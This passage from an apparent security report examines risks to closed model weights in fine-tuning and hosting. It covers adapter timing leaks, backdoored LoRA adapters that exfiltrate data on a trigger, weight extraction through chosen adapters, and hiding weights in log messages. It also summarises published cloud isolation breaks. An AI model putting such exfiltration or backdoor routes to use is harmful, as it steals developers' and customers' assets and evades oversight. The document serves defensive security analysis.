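The delay from loading an adapter could reveal when other customers are active. Zhang, Liang and colleagues explain in *CLIMB* that an accelerator has room for a limited number of adapters and must stop shared work to fetch a missing one. Once customers are using more adapters than fit, the wait for a first token can rise sharply. A customer whose adapter suddenly takes longer to respond could guess that other customers' adapters have pushed it out of memory, but not which customers were responsible.

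If two tenants are allowed to use the same adapter, a fast first answer would suggest to either of them that someone had used it recently. How easy this is to notice depends on where the provider stores adapters. In the image-generation service studied in *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026), loading an adapter took 4.4 seconds on average, which anyone could notice, whereas Punica's 2 milliseconds would be hard to distinguish from other delays.

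*Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) notes that small adapters run more slowly when the server batches them with larger, higher-rank ones. A tenant might therefore detect that someone else was using a large adapter. These studies are about performance, and no known published attack uses adapter loading or rank in this way.

None of these timing signals reveals weights. Multiplying by a matrix takes practically the same time whatever numbers it contains, so the delays depend on the size of the adapter and on what is already in memory. Researchers have demonstrated leaks of customers' prompts and answers, which the provider has to protect, but these leaks don't help anyone copy the base model.

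### A valid file with hostile numbers

A customer could upload a safetensors adapter with the right names, shapes and rank, but with weights chosen to cause harm. The file would pass the checks in vLLM's plugin, which test whether the settings are valid and match the base model. Safetensors would not help either, because it protects against files that run code, and this file contains none.

A backdoored adapter can mislead its users by performing well on its advertised task but behaving differently when a trigger appears in the prompt. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) studies adapters of this kind. In *LoRA backdoor threat* (2026), the software company Red Hat ran a backdoored adapter on vLLM to show how it could send confidential data out through a tool connected to the model. The data was invented, and the tool only wrote to a local file.

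Malicious values in an adapter still give the attacker no way to read the base weights, W, from memory. The server adds the adapter's term, xAB, only to requests that name the adapter, so even extremely large values would spoil those answers but leave W unchanged. Other customers' answers would also be unaffected if the server kept requests apart correctly. If the model had a tool that could open files on the serving machine, a backdoor might use it to reach the weights, but the tool's permissions would then be at fault.

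Errors in handling adapter files are a separate problem. vLLM has an option for serving adapters with two different internal layouts, and it relies on whoever loads an adapter to declare the right one. A wrong declaration puts the adapter's numbers in the wrong places and produces garbage output without an error message. The vLLM project describes this as a risk to the output only. A similar mistake that made the server read past the end of an adapter could be more serious, because other customers' data may be stored next to it.

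The provider of a closed model has one more reason to refuse uploaded adapters. Calculating a model's inner weights from its answers is hard partly because researchers cannot choose the exact inputs to an inner layer. Someone who could upload any adapter would control part of those inputs, and could compare the answers from thousands of chosen adapters. No known study has recovered weights this way, and the attacker would still see only the model's final output. But the provider can easily rule the method out by signing every adapter it trains and loading only files with a valid signature.

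## Fine-tuning a developer's closed model on another company's cloud

Some companies tune and serve closed models that they didn't develop. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own machines, and AWS runs Anthropic's Claude. The company that physically holds and runs the weights is their custodian. If the custodian isn't the developer, the training machines, checkpoints and adapters described so far are all outside the developer's control.

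### Three companies with different secrets

A fine-tuning job on a partner's cloud involves three companies. The developer wants to keep its base weights secret. The customer wants to protect its training data and tuned model, including from the developer, which may sell to the customer's competitors. The cloud provider has to protect both companies' assets while its machines process them in readable form.

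The developer, the cloud provider and the customer all want to keep out outside thieves, but their interests differ on who should be able to look inside the machines. A developer with that access could check on its weights, but it could also read customers' prompts. The cloud provider also has a conflict of interest. Amazon sells its own Nova models and Microsoft its own Phi models, so each competes with the developers whose models it guards.

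### Amazon's deployment accounts

AWS's *Data protection* describes how Amazon Bedrock separates these parties. In each AWS region (a cluster of data centres in one area) where Bedrock is available, the Bedrock team owns and runs one "Model Deployment Account" for each developer. The developer has no access to it. A tuning job then works roughly like this:

1. The developer delivers its model to AWS.
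2. Bedrock makes a deep copy of the developer's inference and training software in the deployment account. A deep copy is complete in itself, so it doesn't depend on the original.
3. The customer creates a role, a set of permissions that Bedrock can use, to let the job read training files from the customer's storage.
4. The job trains the model and writes its metrics to the customer's storage. The tuned model goes into a bucket that AWS controls.

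In step 2, the cloud receives the developer's training software as well as the weights. That software may contain some of the compact design knowledge that RAND treats as a separate asset. A program for adapting a finished model reveals much less than the full method for building one, but a cloud that sold only inference would not need the program at all.

The role in step 3 needs careful limits. The sample policy in AWS's *Model customization access and security* lets only Bedrock use the role, and only for jobs in the customer's own account. This prevents another customer from tricking Bedrock into using permissions meant for someone else's job.

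The same permissions create a possible route out for the weights. The sample role can write to the customer's output bucket, and a customer can connect the job to a private network, where Bedrock places a network interface. If an intruder took over the training process, and that process used these connections directly, the intruder could send data to storage the customer controls. The job normally outputs a small metrics file, so AWS could block a 140 GB upload without affecting honest customers, but a 168 MB adapter would be harder to notice.

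### What the developer cannot see

AWS presents the deployment account as protection for customers. Developers cannot access the account, so they cannot read Bedrock's logs, customers' prompts or the model's answers. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* also says that traffic to and from the model stays inside AWS's network.

| | Developer | Customer | AWS |
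|---|---|---|---|
| Base weights | Has its own copy but cannot open AWS's | Uses them through the service | Holds and runs them |
| Training file | No access | Owns it | Reads it during the job |
| Tuned model | No access | Uses it, without receiving the file | Stores and runs it |
| Bedrock's logs | No access | Can record its own activity | Holds them |

Because of the same barrier, the developer has to rely on AWS's account of what happens to its own weights. It can't check for itself which programs and employees have opened the weight files, count the checkpoints that contain its base model, or confirm that AWS deleted those checkpoints after the model was retired.

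The developer would also struggle to spot customers trying to extract information from the model. An attacker might expose part of an embedding table by running hundreds of tiny training jobs on chosen text, but these jobs would appear in AWS's records, not the developer's. If several clouds offered the same model, the attacker could spread the jobs among them so that no company saw the whole pattern.

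Some of this could be fixed without giving up customers' privacy. AWS could report how often the weight files were opened and by what kind of program, without revealing any customer's text. *Data protection* does not mention such reports, though a private contract could require them. A developer could also hold the key that encrypts its base weights, as Bedrock customers can for their custom models, and would then see every request for the key.

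### OpenAI's models at Microsoft

Microsoft similarly separates OpenAI from the customers who use OpenAI's models on Foundry. Microsoft hosts the models in its own environment, where they do not interact with any service OpenAI operates, and OpenAI cannot see customers' training data, prompts or answers. Microsoft's privacy terms do not describe a separate account for each developer, so its internal boundaries are less clear than Amazon's. Microsoft says it also hosts models that other developers, such as Mistral, sell through its catalogue.

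Microsoft offers reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini and, by invitation, GPT-5, which now goes beyond what OpenAI's public platform offers. Microsoft says the GPT-5 option became generally available to invited customers in May 2026. OpenAI presumably agreed to this, but outsiders can now run fine-tuning jobs on GPT-5's weights at Microsoft when OpenAI itself offers no public way to run them.

Microsoft's service will also outlast OpenAI's. The Microsoft dates below come from the June 2026 schedule published by Microsoft:

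| Model | OpenAI shuts it down | Microsoft lets existing customers train until at least | Microsoft runs tuned versions until |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | 14 January 2027 | 1 April 2027 | 1 October 2027 |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | 14 January 2027 | 14 April 2027 | 14 October 2027 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 23 October 2026 | 14 April 2027 | 14 October 2027 |
| o4-mini | 23 October 2026 | 16 April 2027 | 16 October 2027 |

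These dates are later than the ones Microsoft gave in February, when davevoutila said tuned GPT-4o would end on 31 March 2027. Tuned versions will now run for about eight and a half months after OpenAI's shutdown. Only companies that already tune on Foundry get the extra time. For everyone else, training ends when Microsoft retires the base model. The June schedule set those retirements between 1 and 16 October 2026 for all six models.

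Microsoft's table of tuned models does not list GPT-5. Under Microsoft's general rule, training remains available at least until the base model retires, which for GPT-5 is 6 February 2027. OpenAI plans to remove the same version from its own service about eight weeks earlier, on 11 December 2026.

Supporting tuned models for longer keeps the developer's weights exposed for longer. To run the tuned versions, Microsoft has to keep GPT-4o's weights until October 2027, a year after it planned to retire the base model from ordinary use. Even if OpenAI deleted all its own copies, a thief could still look for one at Microsoft. Demand makes early deletion unlikely. Hundreds of customers have put trillions of tokens through tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, according to davevoutila.

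### Claude's status on Bedrock

For a time, customers could tune one of Anthropic's models in the same way. Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* announced a preview, and the service became generally available on 1 November 2024, according to AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024). AWS described Bedrock as the only fully managed service for tuning Claude. Because Claude 3 Haiku was Anthropic's most compact model, the company had less to lose.

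The service for fine-tuning Claude 3 Haiku on Amazon Bedrock has closed. The July 2026 version of AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* still lists the model, with training available only in the us-west-2 region (Oregon). But AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* shows that the model entered "Legacy" status there on 10 March 2026, and customers cannot start new tuning jobs on a Legacy model. It reached its end of life in that region on 10 September, after which requests fail unless a customer has a private arrangement with the developer. Claude on Bedrock was therefore already closed to new jobs when Sawers listed it among the alternatives to OpenAI's closing service.

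That July list includes no closed model from any other outside developer. Its other 14 entries are Amazon's own models and versions of Meta's open-weight Llama, and AWS had closed all the Llama versions to new jobs by the end of September. AWS still sells ordinary access to newer Claude models through Bedrock, and its *Try the new console experience in Amazon Bedrock* lists OpenAI's latest GPT models there too. AWS is therefore a custodian for both Anthropic and OpenAI, even though neither has a model on the list that is open to new tuning jobs.

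Google Cloud's tuning guides, described earlier, cover Google's own Gemini models and open-weight models. It is unclear whether Google Cloud now lets customers tune another developer's closed model. In 2024, AWS claimed that Bedrock was the only managed service for tuning Claude, which would have ruled out Google for that model, but the claim is too old to show what Google offers in late 2026.

OpenAI's models on Foundry are thus the clearest current example of customers tuning a closed model on machines its developer does not run.

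### What developers have promised

Anthropic's promises about weights on partners' machines have led to a public dispute. In 2025, its framework for managing catastrophic risks, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), set a security standard called ASL-3 for the company's more capable models. Anthropic had to document how those models would meet the standard even in a partner's environment with different safeguards.

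*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that Anthropic could not keep its commitment to protect its model weights from corporate espionage teams. It starts from the premise that a company's weights are at most as secure as its compute providers. On the essay's reading, the espionage teams include those at the companies that host the weights. Executives at a large cloud provider could presumably order their staff to copy files from the provider's machines. If Anthropic had no way to stop that, it was not meeting its commitment.

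Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extended ASL-3 protections to its cloud environments and had made no exceptions. The dispute then became whether a cloud provider's executives count as "insiders", because a May 2025 update had excluded sophisticated insiders from the standard. The standard would cover an attack ordered by those executives only if they counted as people at a rival company rather than as insiders. Critics thought it absurd to call another company's executives insiders. They also pointed to a white paper in which Anthropic asked compute providers for changes to reduce the need for trust, which suggested that those changes were not yet in place.

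The critics' reading of the word seems more natural, but it doesn't prove that anyone at a cloud company could take the weights. That depends on technical details neither side published, such as who can obtain the decryption keys and whether one person could do it alone. The label matters little for measuring exposure, because the same people have the same access whether a policy calls them insiders or outsiders.

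Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place in time. The new version, in force since February 2026, no longer makes that promise unconditionally. A developer's public commitment can therefore change faster than its hosting arrangements.

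Customers also learned little about fine-tuning from the dispute, because Anthropic first applied ASL-3 to a model in May 2025 and the only Claude model they could tune on Bedrock was from 2024. OpenAI does not appear to have made a comparable public commitment about weights that Microsoft or AWS holds.

### Is a large cloud safer than a laboratory?

A large cloud company has some clear advantages over an AI laboratory. It designs much of its own hardware, runs guarded data centres, and has spent years protecting data for banks and governments. Microsoft, for example, restricts how its staff review prompts that its software has flagged for abuse. Reviewers need temporary approval from a manager, work on secured computers and look up individual requests by number. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, the reviewers must also be there. These rules cover customers' text, not weights,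 but a young laboratory may have few controls this strict for anything.

Amazon goes further for inference. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* describes an engine that gives AWS staff no technical means of reaching customers' data, and every Bedrock model now runs on it, according to AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock*. AWS makes this claim about customers' data rather than developers' weights, but if employees cannot read a prompt in a machine's memory, they probably cannot read the weights there either. The claim also covers only inference, so it does not show that training jobs have the same protection.

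Better security at the cloud lowers the total risk only if the cloud's copy replaces a less secure one. Suppose a laboratory has a 2% chance per year of losing its weights and the cloud has a 0.5% chance (both figures are invented). Moving the only copy to the cloud would cut the risk to 0.5%, but adding a second copy there would raise it to about 2.5%. Developers normally keep their own copies for research, so partner hosting usually adds a copy. The exception is a laboratory that already keeps its weights on that cloud's machines, because its risk already includes the cloud's 0.5%.

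Each additional custodian also brings its own administrators, data centres and legal obligations. AWS, for example, lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 31 regions on six continents. Not all of them necessarily hold the weights, since a region can pass requests on to another, but if AWS follows its usual design, Anthropic has a deployment account in every one. A government can order a custodian to hand over what it stores in that government's country, and the developer may not know about the order. Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI are all American, so these partnerships mostly add foreign locations rather than a new home government.

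Customers also influence where tuned models are stored and run. With Microsoft's "Global" deployments, prompts may be processed in any geography where the model is deployed, although stored data stays in the geography the customer chose. A tuned model's weights presumably have to be loaded wherever its prompts are processed. A Bedrock custom model stays in its original region unless the customer copies it, as AWS's *Copy a customized or shared model to use in a Region* (2026) explains. If the model is a full fine-tune or a merged checkpoint, copying it can put a version of the developer's model in another country.

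Most of this exposure comes from hosting rather than fine-tuning. The clouds already sold inference on the closed models that customers could tune there, so tuning gave no additional company custody of the weights. It did add training machines, training software and checkpoints, though not necessarily in many regions. Customers could use Claude 3 Haiku on Bedrock in many regions but train it in only one. Microsoft advertises o4-mini training from at least 13 regions, but a job may not run in the region where the customer starts it.

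The case for using a large cloud is therefore strongest when the developer already depends on it, and weakest when the developer would be adding a new cloud to offer fine-tuning. In either case, the developer can reduce the risk by limiting which models it offers for fine-tuning and where. Anthropic and AWS offered one small model in one region, which exposed less than offering a leading model across a worldwide network would have. The developer could also require the cloud to store customers' adapters without merging them into the model's weights.

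## Documented breaks in customer isolation

Security researchers have repeatedly broken out of the environment an AI hosting service assigned them and reached other people's models, data or software. No publicly known case has exposed a closed model's base weights. Several cases made customers' own trained models accessible, and in one, the files included adapters that the service did not let customers export.

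### Three boundaries

A hosting service has to maintain three boundaries:

- **Between two customers.** One customer's job must not read another's files, prompts or tuned model.
- **Between workloads in one customer's project.** A project is a customer's own area of a cloud, with its own storage, programs and permissions. A company might keep an experimental model and a confidential one in the same project, and the first should not be able to read the second.
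- **Between a customer and the provider.** Customers' code must not reach the provider's own software, credentials or closed models.

The boundary with the provider protects the base weights directly. The other two boundaries also protect them if the provider stores customers' tuned versions of a closed model as merged checkpoints.

Three of the studies below come from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, and concern Vertex AI, Google Cloud's platform for training and running models. When a customer trains or deploys a model on Vertex AI, the work runs in a tenant project, which Google owns and dedicates to that customer's project. Programs in the tenant project act through service accounts, some of which can also read the customer's own project. Anyone who takes over a program can use its service account, so the damage depends on what that account can read.

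### ModeLeak

Unit 42's *ModeLeak*, published in November 2024, describes two flaws. The researchers exploited the first with only permission to create custom training jobs, which run a customer's own code. Their job ran under a Google-managed account that could read and write all the storage in the customer's project and open all the project's tables in BigQuery, Google's database service. An employee with permission only to start training jobs could therefore have read all of that data. The researchers also downloaded some of Google's internal software images (programs packaged ready to run), which their own account could not open, but they could not tell how serious that was.

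The second flaw exposed trained models. The researchers altered an ordinary model so that it gave them control of the machine serving it, then deployed it in their test project. In a real attack, a company might download such a model from a public repository without knowing what it contained. Unit 42 has also described a way to make this more likely. An outsider can re-register a model name that someone has abandoned on Hugging Face, and any cloud catalogue or program that fetches the model by name may then receive the outsider's version.

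The serving account could not create, change or delete anything, but read access is enough to steal a model. The researchers copied every model deployed from the project, including those that other teams had deployed. The files included adapters for fine-tuned language models. Google had disabled the export button for these models, but a hostile model running alongside them could still copy their adapters.

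Unit 42 reports no base weights among the copied files, as one would expect if Google stores adapters separately, but the study does not establish where the base model was. If the same storage had held merged checkpoints, this flaw would have exposed complete closed models.

Google ran tuning, custom code and serving in three separate tenant projects. The separation did not prevent either attack, because the training account had broad access to the customer's project and the serving account could read every deployed model. Google fixed both flaws, as SC Media also reported. Neither attack reached another company's project.

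### Service accounts with too much access

In Unit 42's *Double Agents*, researchers deployed an AI agent (a model that can call other programs) in their own project and used it to obtain the credentials of the Google-managed account it ran under. By default, that account could read everything in the project's storage. The Hacker News covered the research on 31 March 2026 in *Vertex AI Vulnerability Exposes Google Cloud Data and Private Artifacts*.

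Agent hosting and fine-tuning are different products, but they can share storage. Google's tuning jobs for open-weight models write their final checkpoints to the customer's bucket. If a company ran an agent in the same project, someone who took over the agent could have read those tuned weights without accessing a training job.

The same credentials also gave the researchers access to some of Google's own private resources. They downloaded private images that form the core of Google's agent-hosting software and saw the names of other images they had not known about. Files in the tenant project contained some of Google's proprietary source code and the address of a restricted internal bucket, which the credentials could not open. None of this material included model weights, but it could help an attacker look for further flaws.

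Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts Vertex AI uses, and advised customers to replace the default account with their own account that has fewer permissions. It also confirmed that other controls prevent the default account from changing production images, so an intruder could not have used it to plant code that other customers would run. Unit 42 says Google has changed how customers deploy agents, but does not mention any reduction in the default account's permissions.

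Two months earlier, *Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026), written for another security company, XM Cyber, had described similar problems. One involved Ray, a software library for spreading AI work over many machines. A user with a view-only role could take full control of a Ray cluster's main machine and then act as its Google-managed account, which could read and write storage and databases. This appears to be the same type of account that the ModeLeak training job had used 14 months before. The other problem let anyone with permission to update an agent take over the agent's account and read users' chats and stored files.

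Google told Shparaga and Hasson that the services were "working as intended", but passed their report to its product team. That answer is reasonable if customers are supposed to trust everyone they let into a project, but harder to accept for a view-only role, since a company that grants one presumably does not expect its holder to change files.

### Pickle in the Middle

In the other Vertex AI studies, the attacker or a hostile program starts inside the victim's project. Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle*, published in June 2026, describes an attack that needs no access to that project. The flaw was in versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0 of Google's software development kit (SDK), which customers use to upload models. If a customer did not choose a storage location, the SDK used one with a predictable name and did not check who owned it.

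An attacker could therefore claim a customer's default storage location before the customer did. The customer's model would then arrive in the attacker's storage, where the attacker could copy it and swap in a hostile version before Google's service read the file. In their test, the researchers had about 2.5 seconds to do this. The hostile version was a pickle file that ran the attacker's code when the customer deployed the model. The attack worked only if the customer's default location did not already exist in that region, so it mostly affected new customers and those starting in a new region.

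The code then obtained the serving account's credentials. With these, the attack that had crossed from one customer to another could also cross between workloads in the victim's project. In the test, the researchers could read the files of other models deployed from that project, including a complete model with its trained weights. They could also list the project's databases and tables and read some of Google's internal logs.

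The serving account has the same name as the one in ModeLeak, and in both studies it could read other deployments' models. By the time of the later study, Google had fixed the specific flaws that Unit 42 reported in 2024. Either the fix left this access in place, or the access came back later.

Google gave the new report its highest severity rating. It added a random element to the storage name on 31 March 2026 and an ownership check on 15 April, 41 days after Unit 42 reported the flaw. Unit 42 advises developers to update their SDK to get the ownership check.

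Google had already fixed a similar fault in one feature of the same package without removing it from the rest. GitLab's *CVE-2026-2473* (2026) lists that fault as a predictable storage name in Vertex AI Experiments. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-2473 Detail*, an outsider could have used it to run code in another customer's environment and steal or poison models. It affected versions from 1.21.0 up to, but not including, 1.133.0. GCVE (2026) records its exploitation as "none" and gives its publication date as 20 February, 13 days before Unit 42 reported the upload flaw.

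The upload flaw put at risk models that customers held themselves, such as tuned open-weight models. Customers of a closed model never have its base weights to upload, so hijacking an upload could not by itself expose those weights.

### Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP in 2024

The cloud security company Wiz tested several AI hosts in 2024 to see whether one customer could reach another. At Hugging Face, its researchers uploaded a model that ran their code on the shared inference service. Hugging Face labelled uploads it found dangerous but still ran them because many users depended on the pickle format. The researchers found credentials that would have let them move through the cluster, the group of machines running customers' models. Wiz concluded that its researchers could have reached other customers' private models.

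They also tested Spaces, where Hugging Face hosts customers' applications, and found they could read and overwrite other customers' software images in a shared internal store. Overwriting is arguably worse than reading, because customers would then have run the attacker's software.

At Replicate, another hosting company, the break exposed requests instead of files. Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* explains that an uploaded model shared a network connection with a trusted Replicate program. The researchers used this connection to reach a queue holding many customers' prompts and answers, and tested a second account of their own to show that they could read and change them. An attacker could also have queried customers' private models, which might have revealed confidential training data but would not have copied the weights.

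Replicate knew it needed to encrypt its internal traffic but thought that network isolation gave it more time, according to the company's own account, *Shared network vulnerability disclosure* (nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke, 2024). It had missed the shared connection, so both defences failed together. Replicate blocked the attack within 24 hours of speaking with Wiz, just over two weeks after the first report, and found no evidence that anyone had exploited the vulnerability.

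The case closest to a fine-tuning service is SAP AI Core, where customers of the business-software company SAP train and run models. In *SAPwned*, Wiz researchers started with an ordinary training job, which by design let them run their own code. SAP had cut the job off from most of its internal network, but the researchers got around the restriction and found several internal services that required no password. They reached customers' training data and code, and credentials for customers' accounts on other clouds. They also gained administrator control of the cluster and could read and change SAP's software images.

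Wiz bypassed SAP's first fix after 12 days, using two new flaws. SAP finished the repairs in May 2024, and the public learned of the problem in July, almost six months after the first report.

The argument that fine-tuning raises the risk of theft depends on customers being able to turn their influence over a job into read access. Researchers did this at SAP, where they could run their own code without exploiting a flaw because customers supply the training program. Customers who tune a closed model, however, usually supply only data and settings, so an attacker would first have to find a way to run code. The main exception is Python graders, which let customers supply code.

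### One flaw, several providers

Hosting providers often depend on the same software, even when customers see them as unrelated. *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben-Sasson and Riancho, 2025) describes a flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which lets containers use accelerators. A hostile container could use the flaw to reach the underlying machine's files. The two Wiz researchers tried this attack at two providers, and it worked at both.

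As in the earlier study, the researchers found a password at Replicate that opened a central queue of customers' requests. At Paperspace, an AI hosting service owned by DigitalOcean, they obtained powerful credentials for a cluster of more than 700 machines. They report that customers' models, secrets and source code were within reach.

Wiz reported another critical flaw in the same toolkit in 2025. SecurityWeek explains that an attacker could use it to steal the data and models of every other customer on a shared machine. The danger to a closed model depends on what else runs on the machine, and would be greatest if the provider ran customers' graders in containers on its training machines.

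### What the breaks reached

The table sorts the cases by the boundary that failed and the assets exposed. "Possible" means the source says the flaw allowed the access but does not report that anyone used it. A dash means the source reports no access of that kind.

| Case | Boundary broken | Customers' models or adapters | Customers' data | Provider's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModeLeak, training job | Within one project; customer and provider | – | Storage and databases | Internal images |
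| ModeLeak, deployed model | Within one project | All deployed models, with adapters | – | – |
| XM Cyber's two findings | Within one project | – | Storage, databases, chats | – |
| Double Agents | Within one project; customer and provider | – | All storage in the project | Private images, some source code |
| Vertex AI Experiments | Two customers | Possible | – | – |
| Pickle in the Middle | Two customers, then within one project | Uploaded model, other deployed models | Names of databases and tables | – |
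| Hugging Face | Two customers | Possible | Application images | – |
| Replicate, shared network | Two customers | Could be queried but not copied | Prompts and answers | – |
| SAP AI Core | Two customers; customer and provider | Possible | Training data, code, credentials | Images, with permission to change them |
| Replicate, NVIDIA flaw | Two customers | – | Prompts and answers | – |
| Paperspace, NVIDIA flaw | Two customers | Possible | Secrets, source code | – |

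None of the eleven cases involved documented exposure of closed base weights. In six, customers' models were, or may have been, open to copying. Two of those six, ModeLeak and Pickle in the Middle, describe researchers copying or reading trained weights in their own test projects. Only ModeLeak specifically mentions adapters.

The empty column is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Most of these attacks began with a feature that runs models or code supplied by customers, and such features can run on systems that hold no closed model. Researchers who break into such a system will not find a secret base model there, however bad its security is.

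ModeLeak comes closest to testing a closed-model service. Google's platform let customers run their own code in one feature and tune models they could not export in another, and a serving account could read the results of both. Such shared access could allow a job on an open-weight model to reach a closed one. In 2024 it reached customers' adapters, and the published findings do not show that it went further.

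### What the record can show

All eleven entries come from researchers looking for flaws, and none describes a theft. Researchers usually stop once they have proved a point, and often use their own accounts to avoid reading strangers' data, so a thief with the same access might have gone further. But researchers also choose favourable conditions, so the attacks may be harder to carry out in practice. The second ModeLeak attack requires a victim to deploy a poisoned model, and the upload hijack needed a storage location that did not yet exist.

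The record doesn't establish a failure rate either, because researchers rarely report the services they failed to break into, and outsiders don't know how many attempts were made. The number of Google cases may reflect where researchers chose to look, and Google also runs a reward programme for people who report flaws, so the count doesn't show that Google is less secure than AWS or Microsoft.

Most of the findings come from companies that sell protection against such attacks. Unit 42 recommends Palo Alto Networks products in its report, and Hugging Face began using a Wiz product around the time Wiz published its findings about Hugging Face. These companies have a reason to choose alarming examples and describe the possible damage in strong terms. Their commercial interest is little reason to doubt that the flaws existed, because SAP and Replicate fixed what the researchers reported, and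 Google fixed the flaws described in ModeLeak and Pickle in the Middle. It is more debatable whether broad default permissions count as a flaw, as Google's response to XM Cyber shows.

Undisclosed incidents are the largest gap in the public record. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. Replicate said it found no evidence of exploitation, which is reassuring only to the extent that its records would have shown an intruder reading traffic. A provider that discovers a theft may also have reasons not to announce it. The lack of any public case involving closed base weights is therefore some evidence that such thefts are rare or difficult, but it can't rule them out.

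Older findings may also understate how easily attackers will find flaws in future. For Pickle in the Middle, the researchers used a language model to search the SDK for risky patterns, and Unit 42 writes that "Analysis that once took days can now be executed significantly faster." Unit 42 gives no measurements, and people still directed the search. But Google publishes the SDK's code, so an attacker could run the same kind of search. Faster analysis also makes leaked private software, such as the images in Double Agents, more useful to attackers, who can search it for further flaws.

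## How providers isolate training jobs, and what each control stops

Most of the documented breaks began with a customer's code running close to something valuable, or with a service account that could read too much. Amazon's Nova models show how a provider can guard against both, because AWS trains and serves these closed models on machines that customers choose and configure. According to AWS's *Customizing Amazon Nova models on SageMaker AI*, customers can train Nova on Bedrock, where AWS handles all the machines; through SageMaker training jobs, where AWS starts machines for each job and shuts them down afterwards; or on SageMaker HyperPod, where customers create and manage a cluster themselves. HyperPod gives customers the most control, so AWS has the most to restrict there.

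### Fixed recipes

A recipe is a settings file that AWS has written for one training method. The *Amazon SageMaker HyperPod Essential Commands Guide* shows a customer starting a job by naming a recipe, such as LoRA on Nova Micro, and overriding a few of its parameters. The training program comes in a container image from an AWS repository, so a customer cannot simply write a training script that saves a copy of Nova.

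In AWS's sample command, however, the customer supplies the address of the container image as a parameter. If the machines accepted any image, a customer could substitute their own program. AWS appears to prevent this with an allowlist, a list of the only images that may run. *Troubleshooting the Amazon SageMaker HyperPod observability add-on* explains that even AWS's own monitoring software fails to start on these machines if its images are not on the list. The page doesn't mention training images, but it would be odd if the same check didn't apply to them.

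With fixed recipes, customers cannot repair a bug in the training program or try a method that AWS has not packaged. AWS's *Limitations of customizing Amazon Nova models* adds that customers using SageMaker training jobs cannot merge several adapters into one model, and can view their metrics only in TensorBoard, a plotting program. AWS does not support Weights & Biases, an alternative that normally sends metrics to an outside company's servers. AWS gives no reason, but supporting it could mean letting a machine that holds Nova's weights connect to the internet.

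### Restricted instance groups

AWS defines restricted instance groups on HyperPod as specialised groups of instances (rented machines) "for training models like Amazon Nova". One cluster can contain both restricted machines and standard ones, where customers run their own programs.

AWS's *ClusterRestrictedInstanceGroupSpecification* lists what customers can set for a restricted group, including the type and number of machines, storage, network and permissions. It has no field for a start-up script or a custom machine image, either of which could put customer code on the machine before training begins.

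AWS also separates restricted machines from standard ones on the network. This stops a customer's program on a standard machine from probing the restricted machines for unprotected services, as Wiz's researchers did inside SAP's network. According to AWS's troubleshooting guide, the separation sometimes causes programs on standard machines in mixed clusters to fail to look up an AWS address, because the cluster has sent their request to a name server on a restricted machine, which they cannot reach.

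Customers also cannot use `kubectl logs`, the usual command for reading a program's log, because the connection it needs is not available on restricted machines. The command for opening a shell inside a running container normally uses the same connection, so it should fail too.

However, isolation makes permissions less precise. On standard machines, the Pod Identity Agent can give each program its own identity. AWS says the agent is not available on restricted groups because of network isolation, so the monitoring software uses the whole group's role. That role needs the training jobs' permissions as well as permission to send metrics, so a flaw in the monitoring software could expose permissions to read the customer's training data. Nova's weights are probably safer, as long as the role cannot open the escrow bucket directly.

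AWS leaves some of the work to customers. *Orchestrating SageMaker HyperPod clusters with Amazon EKS* tells them to secure outbound traffic from a cluster. This advice covers HyperPod in general, and it is unclear whether restricted instance groups have outbound limits set by AWS that customers cannot loosen. Public documentation of these groups is thin. AWS's *Creating a SageMaker HyperPod EKS cluster with restricted instance group (RIG)* is a short paragraph that sends readers to a workshop.

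### No login and no warm machines

In SageMaker training jobs, customers cannot log in to the machine training Nova, which AWS attributes to "security controls in place". Someone with a login and enough permissions could copy the weights from disk or memory. Without a login, customers also cannot check memory use or watch the accelerators directly when a job goes wrong.

AWS gives the same reason for not allowing warm pools, which keep a machine running after a job so that the next one starts sooner. It does not name the threat, but it is probably leftover data. A customer could train Nova on a machine, then run their own program on it to search the disk and accelerator memory for weights. The LeftoverLocals flaw showed that data can survive in a graphics processor's memory. Starting each job on a fresh machine prevents this, provided AWS wipes the old machine before anyone else uses it.

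This makes the customer wait longer. In the running example, each new machine would need almost two minutes to load the 140 GB base model at ten gigabits per second, in addition to its startup time. The delay matters little for a job that runs overnight, but it is annoying for someone testing settings with many short jobs.

### Curated logs and metrics

In March 2026, AWS let HyperPod customers monitor more of what happens on restricted machines. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker HyperPod now provides comprehensive observability for Restricted Instance Groups* (2026) describes a dashboard that shows how busy the accelerators are, how much data passes between them, and how much storage the job uses. It also includes curated logs of epoch progress, messages from individual training steps, errors, and Python tracebacks (lists of the lines of code that were running when a program crashed). AWS turns the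 feature on automatically for new clusters with restricted groups.

These logs go from a machine that holds the weights to an account the customer controls. A traceback may reveal function names and file locations in AWS's private training program. An intruder who had taken over that program could also hide pieces of the weights in log messages. If the intruder could add 1 MB of text per minute unnoticed, copying the 168 MB adapter would take under three hours, and copying the base model would take 97 days.

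The HyperPod platform is a good place for AWS to filter log text from restricted machines, because the logs pass through it to reach the customer. AWS deliberately leaves Fluent Bit, the log collector used on standard machines, off the restricted ones. The announcement does not describe the filter or give a size limit.

Coarser metrics, such as an average over 100 training steps rounded to two decimal places, would reduce this leakage. But they can hide the one faulty training example that made the loss jump, which is often what the customer is looking for.

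### Endpoints without outbound connections

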